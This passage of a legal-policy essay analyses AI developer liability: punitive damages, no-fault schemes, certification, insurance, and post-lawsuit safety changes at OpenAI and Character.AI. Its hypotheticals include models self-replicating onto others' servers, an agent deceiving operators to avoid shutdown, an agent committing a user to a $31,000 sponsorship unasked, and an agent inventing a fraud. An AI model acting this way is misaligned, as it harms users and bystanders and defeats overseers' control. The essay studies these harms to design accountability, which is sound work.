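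Weil's answer is to charge for the disaster in advance. Punitive damages are an extra sum that a defendant pays on top of compensation. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he proposes setting them so that developers expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause. Nobody can collect full damages after the worst disasters, so courts would add the expected cost of those disasters to the damages for smaller accidents that arise from the same danger. With one kind of near miss, that aim implies

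punitive damages = expected uninsurable harm ÷ probability of a near miss

where "uninsurable" harm is harm that neither the developer nor any plausible insurance policy could pay for.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion, so the expected uninsurable harm is $100 million. The model also has a 1 in 50 chance of a near miss, in which it copies itself onto other companies' computers and does $50 million of damage before engineers stop it. Punitive damages for the near miss would be $100 million divided by 1/50, or $5 billion. Before release, the developer would then expect to pay 1/50 of $5.05 billion, or $101 million, which equals the expected harm from the catastrophe ($100 million) and the near miss ($1 million).

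If better safeguards cost $30 million and halved both risks, the developer would have little reason to install them under ordinary damages, since they would save it only $500,000 in expected damages. With punitive damages, they would save it $50.5 million.

A developer might instead prevent the near misses while leaving the catastrophe just as likely, for example by blocking the one copying method investigators usually notice. Weil acknowledges this danger, so he would give heavy weight to "elasticity", which measures how much the most cost-effective precautions against the smaller harm would also reduce the uninsurable risk. If precautions that cut one kind of accident by 10% also cut the chance of catastrophe by 8%, the elasticity is 0.8. If they cut it by only 1%, the elasticity is 0.1, and punitive damages for the accident should be far lower. A wrong drug dose would probably score low,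 and an agent that deceives its operators to avoid a shutdown would score high.

The most serious practical problem is estimating the probability of the catastrophe. If one expert says 1 in 100,000 and another says 1 in 1,000, the punitive damages in the example would be $5 billion under the first estimate and $500 billion under the second. Weil accepts that there may be no single correct number, and would let juries choose one within the range that reasonable people could reach after hearing expert evidence. But experts on catastrophic AI risk disagree so widely that the range might offer little guidance.

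Existing law is also unfavourable, because punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, and Weil says there is no precedent for basing them on harm that did not occur. He therefore thinks legislation is the more likely route. Even a statute would have to comply with the US Constitution. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court wrote that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be valid, and the award in the example is 100 times the compensation.

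Weil concedes that the method would not work very well if near misses are rare. If the chance of one were 1 in 5,000, the punitive damages would be $500 billion, which the developer could not pay either. Partly for this reason, he would require developers to carry liability insurance, with coverage that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. This gives the insurer, a more cautious company, a say in the release. His proposal still included this requirement when he presented it at a talk announced by Harvard College (2026).

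The University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2025) published a rival proposal that would make other developers jointly pay any damages the responsible firm could not afford, in proportion to the risk each one poses. If $100 billion remained unpaid, a developer with 30% of the industry's measured risk would owe $30 billion. Sharing liability would give developers a reason to watch one another, but it would not help if the harm exceeded the whole industry's assets.

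### Different rules for different harms

General-purpose models do so many things that one rule may not suit them all. Ramakrishnan reports that Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, in their forthcoming *Untangling AI Liability*, argue that negligence should govern some harms, while products liability, strict liability or no liability should govern others. Abraham and Robert Rabin had earlier argued that negligence suits over automated cars would become costly disputes about obscure engineering failures. That is a good reason to stop requiring proof of fault for some accidents, but not necessarily when a chatbot does harm through words that anyone can read.

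Kyle Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, offers a principle for sorting the cases. He would make AI companies pay for physical injuries regardless of fault when three conditions hold:

- The company can reduce the risk more cheaply than anyone else whom the law could influence.
- Consumers have too little reason to protect themselves. For instance, health insurers don't charge people more for using risky AI products.
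- The remaining accidents are separate enough to insure, like individual surgical injuries.

Logue outlines a federal scheme modelled on workers' compensation. An agency would decide claims, companies would pay fixed benefits for covered injuries, and victims could no longer sue in tort. The woman whose brakes failed after an AI agent deleted a bicycle shop's records might receive her medical costs without proving anything about how the developer tested the agent, but she would give up the chance of a large jury verdict.

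Logue would keep fault-based rules for most financial advice, because a market crash hits every investor at once and no company can insure against it. If an AI adviser carefully recommends a fund that then falls by 30%, the customer would bear the loss. But if the adviser buys 10,000 shares instead of the 1,000 she ordered, Logue would make the company pay even if it was not careless.

General-purpose models create a problem for Logue's third condition, that losses be separate, because a bad update could give thousands of people the wrong drug dose on the same day. Logue's reasoning suggests excluding these mass accidents from the scheme, although their victims may need help most. Treating physical and financial harm differently is also a problem. The same deletion harmed both the bicycle shop and its injured customer, but only the customer would receive no-fault benefits.

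Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, sorts cases by what the user and the AI were doing together. In one example, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed that he would pay about $31,000 for a sponsorship. Yao would use the interaction log to find where the agent departed from the authorised plan. If an agent follows its own course without checking with the user, Yao would compare it to an employee who wanders off on private business, and would also apply strict products liability. He would look to the rules on professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation when a user relies on the AI's expertise. This approach helps divide responsibility between user and developer, but it offers less guidance about bystanders, who had no interaction with the AI.

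### Developers as professionals

Another proposal is to borrow the rules on professional malpractice, which is negligence by professionals such as doctors or lawyers. Chinmayi Sharma's *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025) suggests a professional standard of care for AI developers, modelled on medicine. Choi explains that courts judge doctors by the customs of their profession. A doctor who follows a recognised minority school of treatment meets the standard even if most colleagues strongly disagree. Choi thinks this approach may suit AI developers because their methods are still changing and nobody has shown which are best.

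A developer could still lose a suit over an obviously unacceptable practice, and experts would have to testify about the industry's customs, which would make those customs public. Choi recommends compiling a list of the worst practices, as some organisations have begun to do in cybersecurity. Claimants would benefit most from avoiding the economic loss rule, which does not apply to professional malpractice.

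The standard could also protect an industry that is careless as a whole. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but Judge Hand, who later wrote *Carroll Towing*, held the tugs' owners responsible because an entire industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution. The owners would have had a good defence under a standard based on custom. This concern is particularly relevant to frontier AI because only a handful of companies set the customs.

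### Protection in exchange for certification

Policy researcher Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes reducing developers' liability in return for supervision. The government would authorise private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Participation would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from tort suits over users' misuse of their models.

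Ball's case for the plan is that AI changes too quickly for ordinary regulation. Some rules identified frontier models by features that soon became a poor guide because of a new training method. A private body could examine the whole company, including its internal use of models, and change its methods as the technology developed. Several bodies could try different approaches and pass safety information between developers that might break competition law by sharing it directly. Ball's proposal demands much more of developers than the Illinois shield, which a developer could obtain mainly by publishing its own plan.

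Certifiers that compete for developers' business may be tempted to make certification easy. Credit-rating agencies faced a similar temptation before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers paid them to rate mortgage securities. Ball anticipates a "race to the bottom" and relies on government oversight of certifiers, among other safeguards, to prevent it. The effectiveness of that oversight would depend largely on whether officials understood the technology well enough to recognise a lax certifier.

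A more basic problem with the plan is its unfairness to victims. Someone injured by a user usually has no contract with the developer and receives nothing in return for losing the right to sue. The user may be dead, in prison or unable to pay damages. Better oversight might prevent some attacks, but it would not compensate people injured in the others. A legislature could reduce the unfairness by requiring certified developers to pay into a fund for victims of misuse.

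In *How Should AI Liability Work*, Ball concedes that people who want liability to produce a "race to the top" on safety have a point. His plan leaves consumer protection and civil rights law in place, so the state attorneys general could continue their suits over OpenAI's advertising.

### The four claims under each proposal

The family of the man who killed himself would gain most from Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule or from strict liability, because both reduce the burden of proving breach. Under either, the family would still have to prove that he would have lived without the chatbot's encouragement. *Tate* would also remain a problem in California, because it treats a freely chosen suicide as a superseding cause in negligence cases. The family could argue that if a court uses the substance of an intentional wrong to define the duty, it should also apply the more generous causation rule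 that *Tate* uses for intentional harm. No-fault compensation might avoid the question of fault, but workers' compensation laws commonly exclude deliberate self-injury, and a scheme modelled on them might do the same. Under Ball's plan, the result would depend on how the statute defined misuse. OpenAI used that word for Adam Raine's conversations, so a loosely drafted statute could block this family's claim as well.

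The wounded student already has a good argument that the developer owed a duty of care if the chatbot made the attack more dangerous. Ramakrishnan rejects complete immunity for misuse, but he thinks judges may need to dismiss many misuse claims early to protect useful services. His malfunction rule would help the student if the model coached a user who was evidently planning to kill, but not if it answered an innocent-looking question about busy lunch hours. Strict liability would not help in that second case either, because telling someone when a building is crowded is not an abnormally dangerous activity. None of the proposals would clearly require a developer to report a dangerous user to the police. Ball's plan would bar the student's claim against a certified developer.

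The defrauded consumer needs Ramakrishnan's new duty, because strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities covers physical harm and a court would have to extend it to reach her loss. This leaves a gap in Weil's proposal. An agent that invents a fraud on its own may be the kind of warning sign for which he wants punitive damages, but a claimant generally must first win a claim for the harm she suffered. The malpractice standard would not help the consumer much, because she was not the developer's client. Ball's protection should not apply if the agent lied without being told to, but it would if a swindler had used the model to write the lies.

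The travel company would benefit most from the malpractice standard. As a client, it could claim that the developer owed it a professional duty, which would overcome the economic loss rule. The cap might still limit that claim. Ethical rules generally forbid lawyers to limit their liability for future malpractice unless the client has independent legal advice, but a legislature or professional body would have to create such a rule for AI developers. The other proposals would do little for the company, because a mistaken cancellation is neither a crime nor a physical injury.

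| Proposal | Family of suicidal user | Shooting victim | Defrauded consumer | Business with a damage cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider negligence | Eases proof of breach; leaves causation and the suicide defence | Eases proof of breach if the model knowingly helped; leaves causation and any failure to report | Removes the economic loss rule and eases proof of breach | Leaves the economic loss rule and the cap |
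| Strict liability with punitive damages | Removes breach if the rule covers chatbots; leaves causation | Probably leaves every obstacle if the model gave only ordinary information | Leaves the economic loss rule unless a statute covers financial harm | Leaves the economic loss rule and the cap |
| Different rules for different harms: no-fault compensation for physical harm | Removes breach, but may exclude suicide; ends the right to sue if covered | Removes breach if the injury arose from the use of AI; ends the right to sue if covered | Leaves most obstacles, since the agent was not her adviser | Leaves the cap; may remove breach if the model wrongly carried out an order |
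| Different rules for different harms: malpractice standard | Supports a duty to the user; may make breach harder to prove | Leaves every obstacle, since the victim was not a client | Leaves the economic loss rule, since she was not a client | Removes the economic loss rule; leaves the cap |
| Certification | Leaves every obstacle; adds an immunity if "misuse" includes self-harm | Adds an immunity for certified developers | Leaves every obstacle; adds an immunity only if a user caused the fraud | Leaves the economic loss rule and the cap |

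## What the threat of liability does to developers' safety work

Most proposals for stricter liability assume that a developer will take more care if it has to pay for the harm its models cause. A doctrine that blocks one type of claim weakens the developer's financial reason to prevent that type of harm.

Suppose a developer's agents cause strangers $10 million a year in physical injuries and $90 million in purely financial losses. A test for dishonest sales agents would cost $5 million and prevent $30 million of fraud. A check on medical answers would cost the same and prevent $6 million of injuries. If the economic loss rule blocks the fraud victims' claims, the test saves the developer nothing in damages, while the check saves it $6 million. The developer therefore has a financial reason to build the check and skip the test, even though the test would prevent five times as much harm.

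Lawsuits put pressure on developers beyond the threat of damages. Ramakrishnan cites studies that found companies worried more about bad publicity from a lawsuit than about the money they might lose, and research showing that injured people's lawyers helped start car recalls by investigating defects themselves. Both effects depend on the case getting far enough for the facts to come out. If a court rules on a motion to dismiss that the developer had no duty, the developer avoids damages and the suit ends before discovery, so the public may never learn what the company knew.

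The courts are also slow. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that years or even decades can pass between filing and final judgment. A developer may have replaced the model several times by then. But they add that the prospect of a long, expensive case can influence a company well before any verdict.

### Developers that cannot pay

Ramakrishnan's example of a developer with $5 billion in assets showed why strict liability loses its effect when the harm exceeds what a company owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) had analysed this problem in general. It explains that an electricity company with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant it should not build, and spend too little on safety, even though an accident could cause billions of dollars in losses.

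In his model, p(x) is the probability of an accident when the company spends x on care. If an accident would cause a loss L, society does best when the company chooses x to minimise

x + p(x) × L

A company with assets A smaller than L, if strictly liable and indifferent to risk, will instead minimise

x + p(x) × A

Suppose an AI agent that manages hospital prescriptions has a 2% chance of a failure that would cause $500 million in injuries, an expected harm of $10 million. A $3 million safeguard would cut the chance to 1%, preventing $5 million of expected harm, so it is worth installing. But a developer with $40 million in assets can't pay more than that in damages, so its expected damages are only $0.8 million. Under strict liability, the safeguard would save the developer $0.4 million, so it would rather take the risk.

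The table compares this developer with two larger ones. For negligence, it assumes that a jury would find a developer careless if it didn't use the safeguard and careful if it did.

| Developer's assets | Expected damages without the safeguard | Saved by the safeguard under strict liability | Saved by the safeguard under negligence | Rules under which it pays to install it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
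| $40 million | $0.8 million | $0.4 million | $0.8 million | Neither |
| $200 million | $4 million | $2 million | $4 million | Negligence only |
| $600 million | $10 million | $5 million | $10 million | Both |

Negligence gives the middle developer a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does because, as in the $5 billion example, reasonable care removes its whole liability. Shavell proves the general result that companies start taking proper care at a lower level of assets under negligence than under strict liability. In the example, the levels are $150 million and $300 million, respectively. Ramakrishnan adds that a company's chief lawyer can use this argument to tell executives that good testing may save the firm from bankruptcy. The advantage disappears if a court rules that the developer owed no duty, because the safeguard then does not reduce the developer's damages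 at any level of assets.

Strict liability can fail to encourage precautions that limit the size of an accident. Suppose that, for the same $3 million, an automatic shut-off would leave the chance of failure at 2% but halve the damage to $250 million. It would also prevent $5 million of expected harm, but under strict liability the developer with $200 million would gain nothing from it, because an accident would bankrupt the company either way. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2005) show in *Judgment Proofness under Four Different Precaution Technologies* that the best legal response depends on whether a precaution reduces the probability of an accident or its size.

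Ramakrishnan also warns that after an accident, a developer that expects a ruinous judgment in two years has little left to lose, so it may take bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. A company building advanced AI could race to release its next model with less testing.

The judgment-proof problem doesn't matter much in a suit like *Raine*, since OpenAI can easily pay damages for one death. It is serious for small deployers, small developers, and any developer whose model could cause a catastrophe.

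### Insurance

A company that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause has little reason to insure against all of it, even though insurance could solve part of the problem by making more money available to victims. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 in assets might cause $100,000 of harm. If he buys full insurance, 70% of his premium pays for losses the victim would otherwise bear, so he may sensibly buy less cover or none.

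If a developer buys liability insurance, the effect on safety depends on what the insurer can observe. An insurer that can easily check a precaution will charge less to customers who take it. If it cannot, the insured company has less reason to be careful, because the insurer will pay for the harm. Shavell gives the example of how well a power company trains its nuclear plant operators, which is hard to check. Similarly, an AI insurer could confirm that a chatbot has software for detecting suicidal users, but would find it harder to judge whether the staff who read the alerts make good decisions.

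A legislature could make insurance compulsory, as Weil proposes for AI, or require companies to hold minimum assets. The argument for a minimum is that people whose assets at least equal the harm they might cause have the right incentives under liability (Shavell 2005). But a minimum would also shut out small companies whose products do more good than harm.

Insurers have been cautious about AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for much of the American insurance industry, produced optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion. In October the newspaper had reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300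 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources disputed the figure, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to pay claims.

In 2025, some insurers at Lloyd's of London began backing a policy, designed by the company Armilla, that covers certain losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Such policies encourage testing because the insurer has to measure the tool's initial performance to tell whether it has declined.

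An insurance exclusion affects large and small companies differently. A large developer without insurance pays for harm out of its own funds, so it may become more careful. A small business that uses a chatbot to advise customers may instead become judgment-proof, so an injured customer could win a case and collect almost nothing.

### OpenAI's changes after *Raine*

The Raines sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. That day, the company published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which promised parental controls "soon" and said OpenAI was exploring ways for teenagers to name an emergency contact. On 2 September, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), the company said that within a month parents would be able to link their accounts to their children's and receive a notification if the system detected acute distress. The controls went live on 29 September.

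OpenAI's notifications to parents address one of the Raines' main complaints, that the company's software had flagged hundreds of Adam's messages and nobody had told his family. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), trained staff review possible signs of self-harm and contact the parents by email, text message and phone alert if they see acute distress. Parents receive these notifications only if they and their teenager have agreed to link their accounts.

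OpenAI had started some of this work before the suit. Three weeks earlier, in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it introduced break reminders and said it was developing better ways to detect distress. It also says it began building the parental controls earlier in 2025. The suit therefore cannot explain all of this work, but it may well explain why OpenAI moved from a general promise to a specific feature with a deadline within a week of 26 August.

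OpenAI also faced pressure from outside the lawsuit. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Launches Parental Controls for ChatGPT After Teen’s Death* (2025) notes that the suit followed a series of reports of harm to heavy users. On 11 September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, asked OpenAI, Character Technologies and several other companies for information about their chatbots' effects on children, according to Fortune (2025). FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson called protecting children online a top priority. OpenAI also consulted the attorneys general of California and Delaware about the parental controls. Both were then reviewing its plan to restructure as a company, so OpenAI had a strong reason to satisfy them.

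Whatever caused the changes, OpenAI reports in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that its update to ChatGPT's main model that autumn improved answers in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians who compared answers judged that the new model gave 52% fewer undesirable ones than GPT-4o, the model Adam had used. In an automated test of more than 1,000 such conversations, 91% of the new model's answers met OpenAI's standards, up from 77% for the version released in August. The tests and standards are OpenAI's own, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, but their disagreement is unlikely to explain so large an improvement over GPT-4o.

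OpenAI does not credit the lawsuits for its safety improvements. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), it said it would keep improving its technology "independent of any litigation". This is weak evidence either way, since a company being sued has an obvious reason not to say that the suits made its product safer. When OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) mentioned the pending suits, but regulators and child-safety groups had also been asking for stronger protections.

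### Police referrals after Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI's stated rule in August 2025 was that it might report a user to the police if its reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. Its leaders had applied a similar rule that June when they decided not to report Jesse Van Rootselaar. Some of the dozen or so employees who had reviewed her account disagreed with the decision, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026).

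OpenAI made its most important change before the shooting. In a letter to the Canadian government on 26 February 2026, OpenAI vice president O'Leary (2026) wrote that the company had made its criteria for referring users more flexible "several months ago". Reviewers could now refer a user who had not mentioned the target, method and timing of an attack. She said that under the new criteria OpenAI would have reported the account it had closed in June.

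The letter also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who open new accounts. Political pressure is the most likely reason for those promises. Canadian ministers had summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa two days earlier, and The Logic reports that they threatened to write the changes into two planned bills if the company did not act. Reuters' *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures* (2026) also describes the letter as a response to the ministers. OpenAI may have expected the seven American suits, which came two months later, on 29 April, but the ministers' threat was more immediate.

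A change OpenAI made on 13 July is more plausibly an effect of the suits. The company began alerting parents when it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity, according to an update to *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), the Swedish version of its parental controls announcement. This addresses the families' complaint that OpenAI closed an account and told nobody. But the new alert would have reached Van Rootselaar's mother only if the two had linked their accounts.

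### Character.AI and minors

On the day Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024, the company introduced changes meant to stop minors from having sexual conversations with its chatbots, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. It almost certainly began work on them earlier, either because it planned to make them anyway or because it expected trouble.

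A year later, Character.AI took the much more expensive step of deciding to end open-ended conversations for users under 18, as Nolan (2025) reports in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*. The ban took full effect on 25 November 2025, after several weeks in which minors could chat for no more than two hours a day. SiliconANGLE (2025) estimated that the app would lose about 10% of its 20 million users.

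By the time of the ban, Judge Conway had let most of Garcia's claims proceed, and several other families had sued. The company attributed the ban to news reports and questions from regulators. Two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, had announced a bill on AI companions and children the day before. The lawsuits probably contributed, because a company that expects to pay damages for harm to children has less to gain from serving them, especially if most of them use the app for free. The ban also shows a drawback of liability, since it shut out teenagers who had used the app without trouble.

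Meta's example suggests that publicity by itself can prompt safety changes. In August 2025 Meta restricted its chatbots' romantic conversations with teenagers after journalists published internal guidelines that had allowed them, although it was not defending a suit like *Raine*. In all these cases the suits, news reports and official inquiries came so close together that nobody can reliably separate their effects. The timing is consistent with suits speeding up safety work that companies had already begun, but it doesn't show what the companies would have done without the suits.

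### Evidence from medicine and aviation

Researchers can better isolate the effect of liability in older fields, where some states changed their laws and others didn't. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, studied five states that capped certain malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005. They compared preventable problems in those states' hospitals, such as infections after surgery, with those in states that made no such change. Safety gradually worsened in the states with caps, as deterrence theory predicts.

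Frakes and Gruber's *Defensive Medicine* (2019) compared active-duty soldiers treated in American military hospitals, who could not sue for malpractice, with their family members, who could. It also used the closure of some military hospitals, which moved patients to civilian ones where everyone could sue. Immunity from suit reduced spending on hospital care by about 5%, with no detectable harm to patients. This suggests that doctors who feared lawsuits were ordering extra care that did little good.

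The second result is more typical. Mello and colleagues (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, reviewed 37 studies and concluded that greater liability was generally not associated with better care. One exception comes from Frakes and Jena (2016), who found signs in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* that treatment improved when states began to hold doctors to a higher clinical standard, but no deterioration when states capped damages. If the same is true of AI, a clear standard for testing models might do more for safety than larger damages awards.

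Product liability can also change what customers do. A 1994 federal statute protected the makers of small aircraft from most suits once a plane was 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, compared planes before and after they reached that age. The probability of an accident fell by about 13.6% when the manufacturer's liability ended, apparently because owners flew less and took more care. A business might likewise supervise an AI agent more closely if it knew it could not recover its losses from the developer. That supports enforcing damage caps against companies like the travel firm whose model cancelled its bookings, but it is a poor argument for blocking claims by bystanders, who cannot supervise someone else's agent.

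Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, studied a sudden rise in liability risk for companies that supplied plastics for medical implants. Patents for new implants then fell sharply compared with patents for other devices. Goldman fears this outcome if courts treat every supplier of a language model as a component maker, though a model plays a far larger part in a chatbot than plastic does in many implants.

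The medical studies are an imperfect guide to AI. A doctor treats one patient at a time, carries insurance that pays most claims, and often pays the same premium as a more careful colleague. A developer's single decision about a safeguard affects millions of conversations. These differences suggest that developers would respond more strongly to liability than doctors do. Medicine also already had licensing, professional training and hospital reviews when these studies began, which left less for liability to improve. Liability may have more effect in an industry with little other regulation.

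### The incentive not to investigate

Liability can also discourage a developer from learning about dangers. Ramakrishnan argues that a company that tests its product and records the results creates evidence for future claimants. The records may help prove that the product caused an injury. They may also show that the company knew of the danger, which exposes it to punitive damages. The company can use the same records to show that it was careful, but only if it responded well to what it found.

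Suppose a model worsens some users' delusions and will cause 40 serious injuries, each worth $5 million in damages. At present only ten of the victims could prove their case, so the developer expects to pay $50 million. A $2 million study would identify the cause and allow a fix that prevents 36 of the injuries. The other four victims could then use the study to win $20 million in total.

The study is worth commissioning if the fix costs $20 million, which brings the developer's total bill to $42 million. If the fix costs $60 million, the total rises to $82 million, and the developer saves money by skipping the study. Skipping it is bad for everyone else, because the study and the fix would prevent $180 million of harm for $62 million. If the developer commissioned the study and then did nothing, it could face all 40 claims and punitive damages.

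The same concern can affect how a developer releases a model. When people use a model through the developer's own service, the company's logs can show that an attacker used it. When the company publishes the weights, victims may never discover which model the attacker used. Ramakrishnan points out that the developer therefore has a reason to publish the weights, even though doing so is riskier, but under negligence it must also consider that a jury might find that choice careless.

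He thinks the problem is worse for AI than for most products. Drug companies and carmakers also have reasons not to look for dangers, but regulators can require them to test their products and disclose the results. Governments have far less power to require this of AI developers, and they depend on those developers to discover risks that nobody yet understands well.

The Tumbler Ridge suits give his argument some support because they rely heavily on what OpenAI's systems and staff had flagged. If OpenAI had never searched for violent users, the families might still have sued over ChatGPT's answers, but they would have had almost no case that the company failed to report a known threat. Jane Doe's stalking case also relies on an internal flag. She alleges that a human reviewer restored the man's account after OpenAI's system had flagged it, according to her law firm, Edelson PC (2026). The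 suit in *Garcia* similarly relied on Google's internal research on LaMDA.

A lawyer advising another developer could unfortunately conclude from this that the developer should monitor less or keep fewer records of the findings. OpenAI has publicly moved in the opposite direction. In the February letter, it promised to review the thresholds of its automated detection and to look harder for banned users. In October 2025, while the *Raine* suit was pending, it published an estimate that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Claimants can use that figure to argue that their relatives' deaths were foreseeable.

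These disclosures are evidence against Ramakrishnan's strongest claim, that a company facing suits will stop investigating, but such a company may still investigate less. OpenAI was under intense scrutiny, which may have outweighed its lawyers' caution, and outsiders cannot count the studies that a company decided not to start. OpenAI has also tried to keep Van Rootselaar's conversations secret. In Bond, strategy chief Jason Kwon describes investigators who come to work knowing they may have to make a decision they'll think about for the rest of their lives. Such investigators might write less candidly if they expected a claimant's lawyer to read their notes.

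### Duties to test, privilege and mandatory reporting

Courts can discourage companies from staying ignorant of risks by requiring them to investigate. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held asbestos manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and said they had a duty to test their products. Under that approach, a developer that avoids studying delusions is liable for dangers that a reasonable study would have revealed. This works well when the danger lies in the model itself. But the claimant must still prove what the study would have found and that the company would then have prevented the injury, which is difficult when no study was done.

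A duty to test is less useful in a suit over a failure to call the police. In *Nally*, the pastors had no duty to prevent a young man's death even though they actually knew he was suicidal. A court that would not require OpenAI to act on what its staff knew is unlikely to require it to find out more. If courts create a duty to report threats, they should extend it to threats that reasonable monitoring would have detected, so that a company cannot avoid the duty by reviewing fewer conversations.

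A claimant in an American court generally cannot use a safety improvement made after an injury to prove that the defendant was negligent. Without this rule, a company might delay the improvement until the trial was over. But California's supreme court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's version of the rule does not apply to strict products liability, so the Raines could try to use the parental notifications to support their product claim.

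The rule also does not cover changes made before the injury. OpenAI loosened its criteria for police referrals after it closed Van Rootselaar's account and, according to O'Leary, before the attack. The families can probably use that change as evidence that more flexible criteria were practical. They can also ask why OpenAI did not apply the new criteria to accounts it had closed under the old ones.

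A broader privilege would let companies keep their internal safety findings out of court. Existing privilege protects confidential communications with lawyers who are giving legal advice, but not the underlying facts, as the US Supreme Court made clear in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981). Investigators deciding whether a user is dangerous are doing ordinary safety work, so OpenAI could not make their conclusions privileged just by copying in a lawyer. Congress gave hospitals broader protection in a 2005 statute, which covers certain reports about medical errors that they send to specialist safety organisations.

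A similar statute for AI developers might encourage frank reporting, but a broad one would take away the evidence that makes the Tumbler Ridge claims plausible. A reasonable compromise would protect reports that developers share with a regulator or one another, but let claimants obtain original records such as flags, chat logs and decisions about particular users.

Mandatory reporting would reduce a developer's discretion. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) uses the Tumbler Ridge case to discuss a legal framework for reporting serious online threats. Congress could model a reporting law for threats of violence on the existing American law that requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they discover. That law does not require services to search for the material, so under a direct copy a developer could avoid the duty to report threats by not looking for them.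 A better statute would also require reasonable monitoring and set a reporting threshold high enough to limit false alarms.

Ramakrishnan suggests several penalties that could counteract the incentive to stay ignorant. A developer that loses a suit might pay extra damages if it failed to investigate and disclose the harm, or did not hire independent experts to look for such risks. After a catastrophe, directors who did not arrange outside investigations could be personally liable. He would also consider penalising a developer that omitted a safeguard a comparable company was already using.

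He doubts that any of this would be enough, because the penalties apply only after someone has been hurt and has won a case, which is too late for the largest harms. In 2024 he argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. He now writes that they are emerging, and that developers should have a legal duty to investigate risks under the supervision of government officials or independent experts. The supervisors could insist on a test before a model was released, so a developer could not avoid scrutiny by declining to run it.
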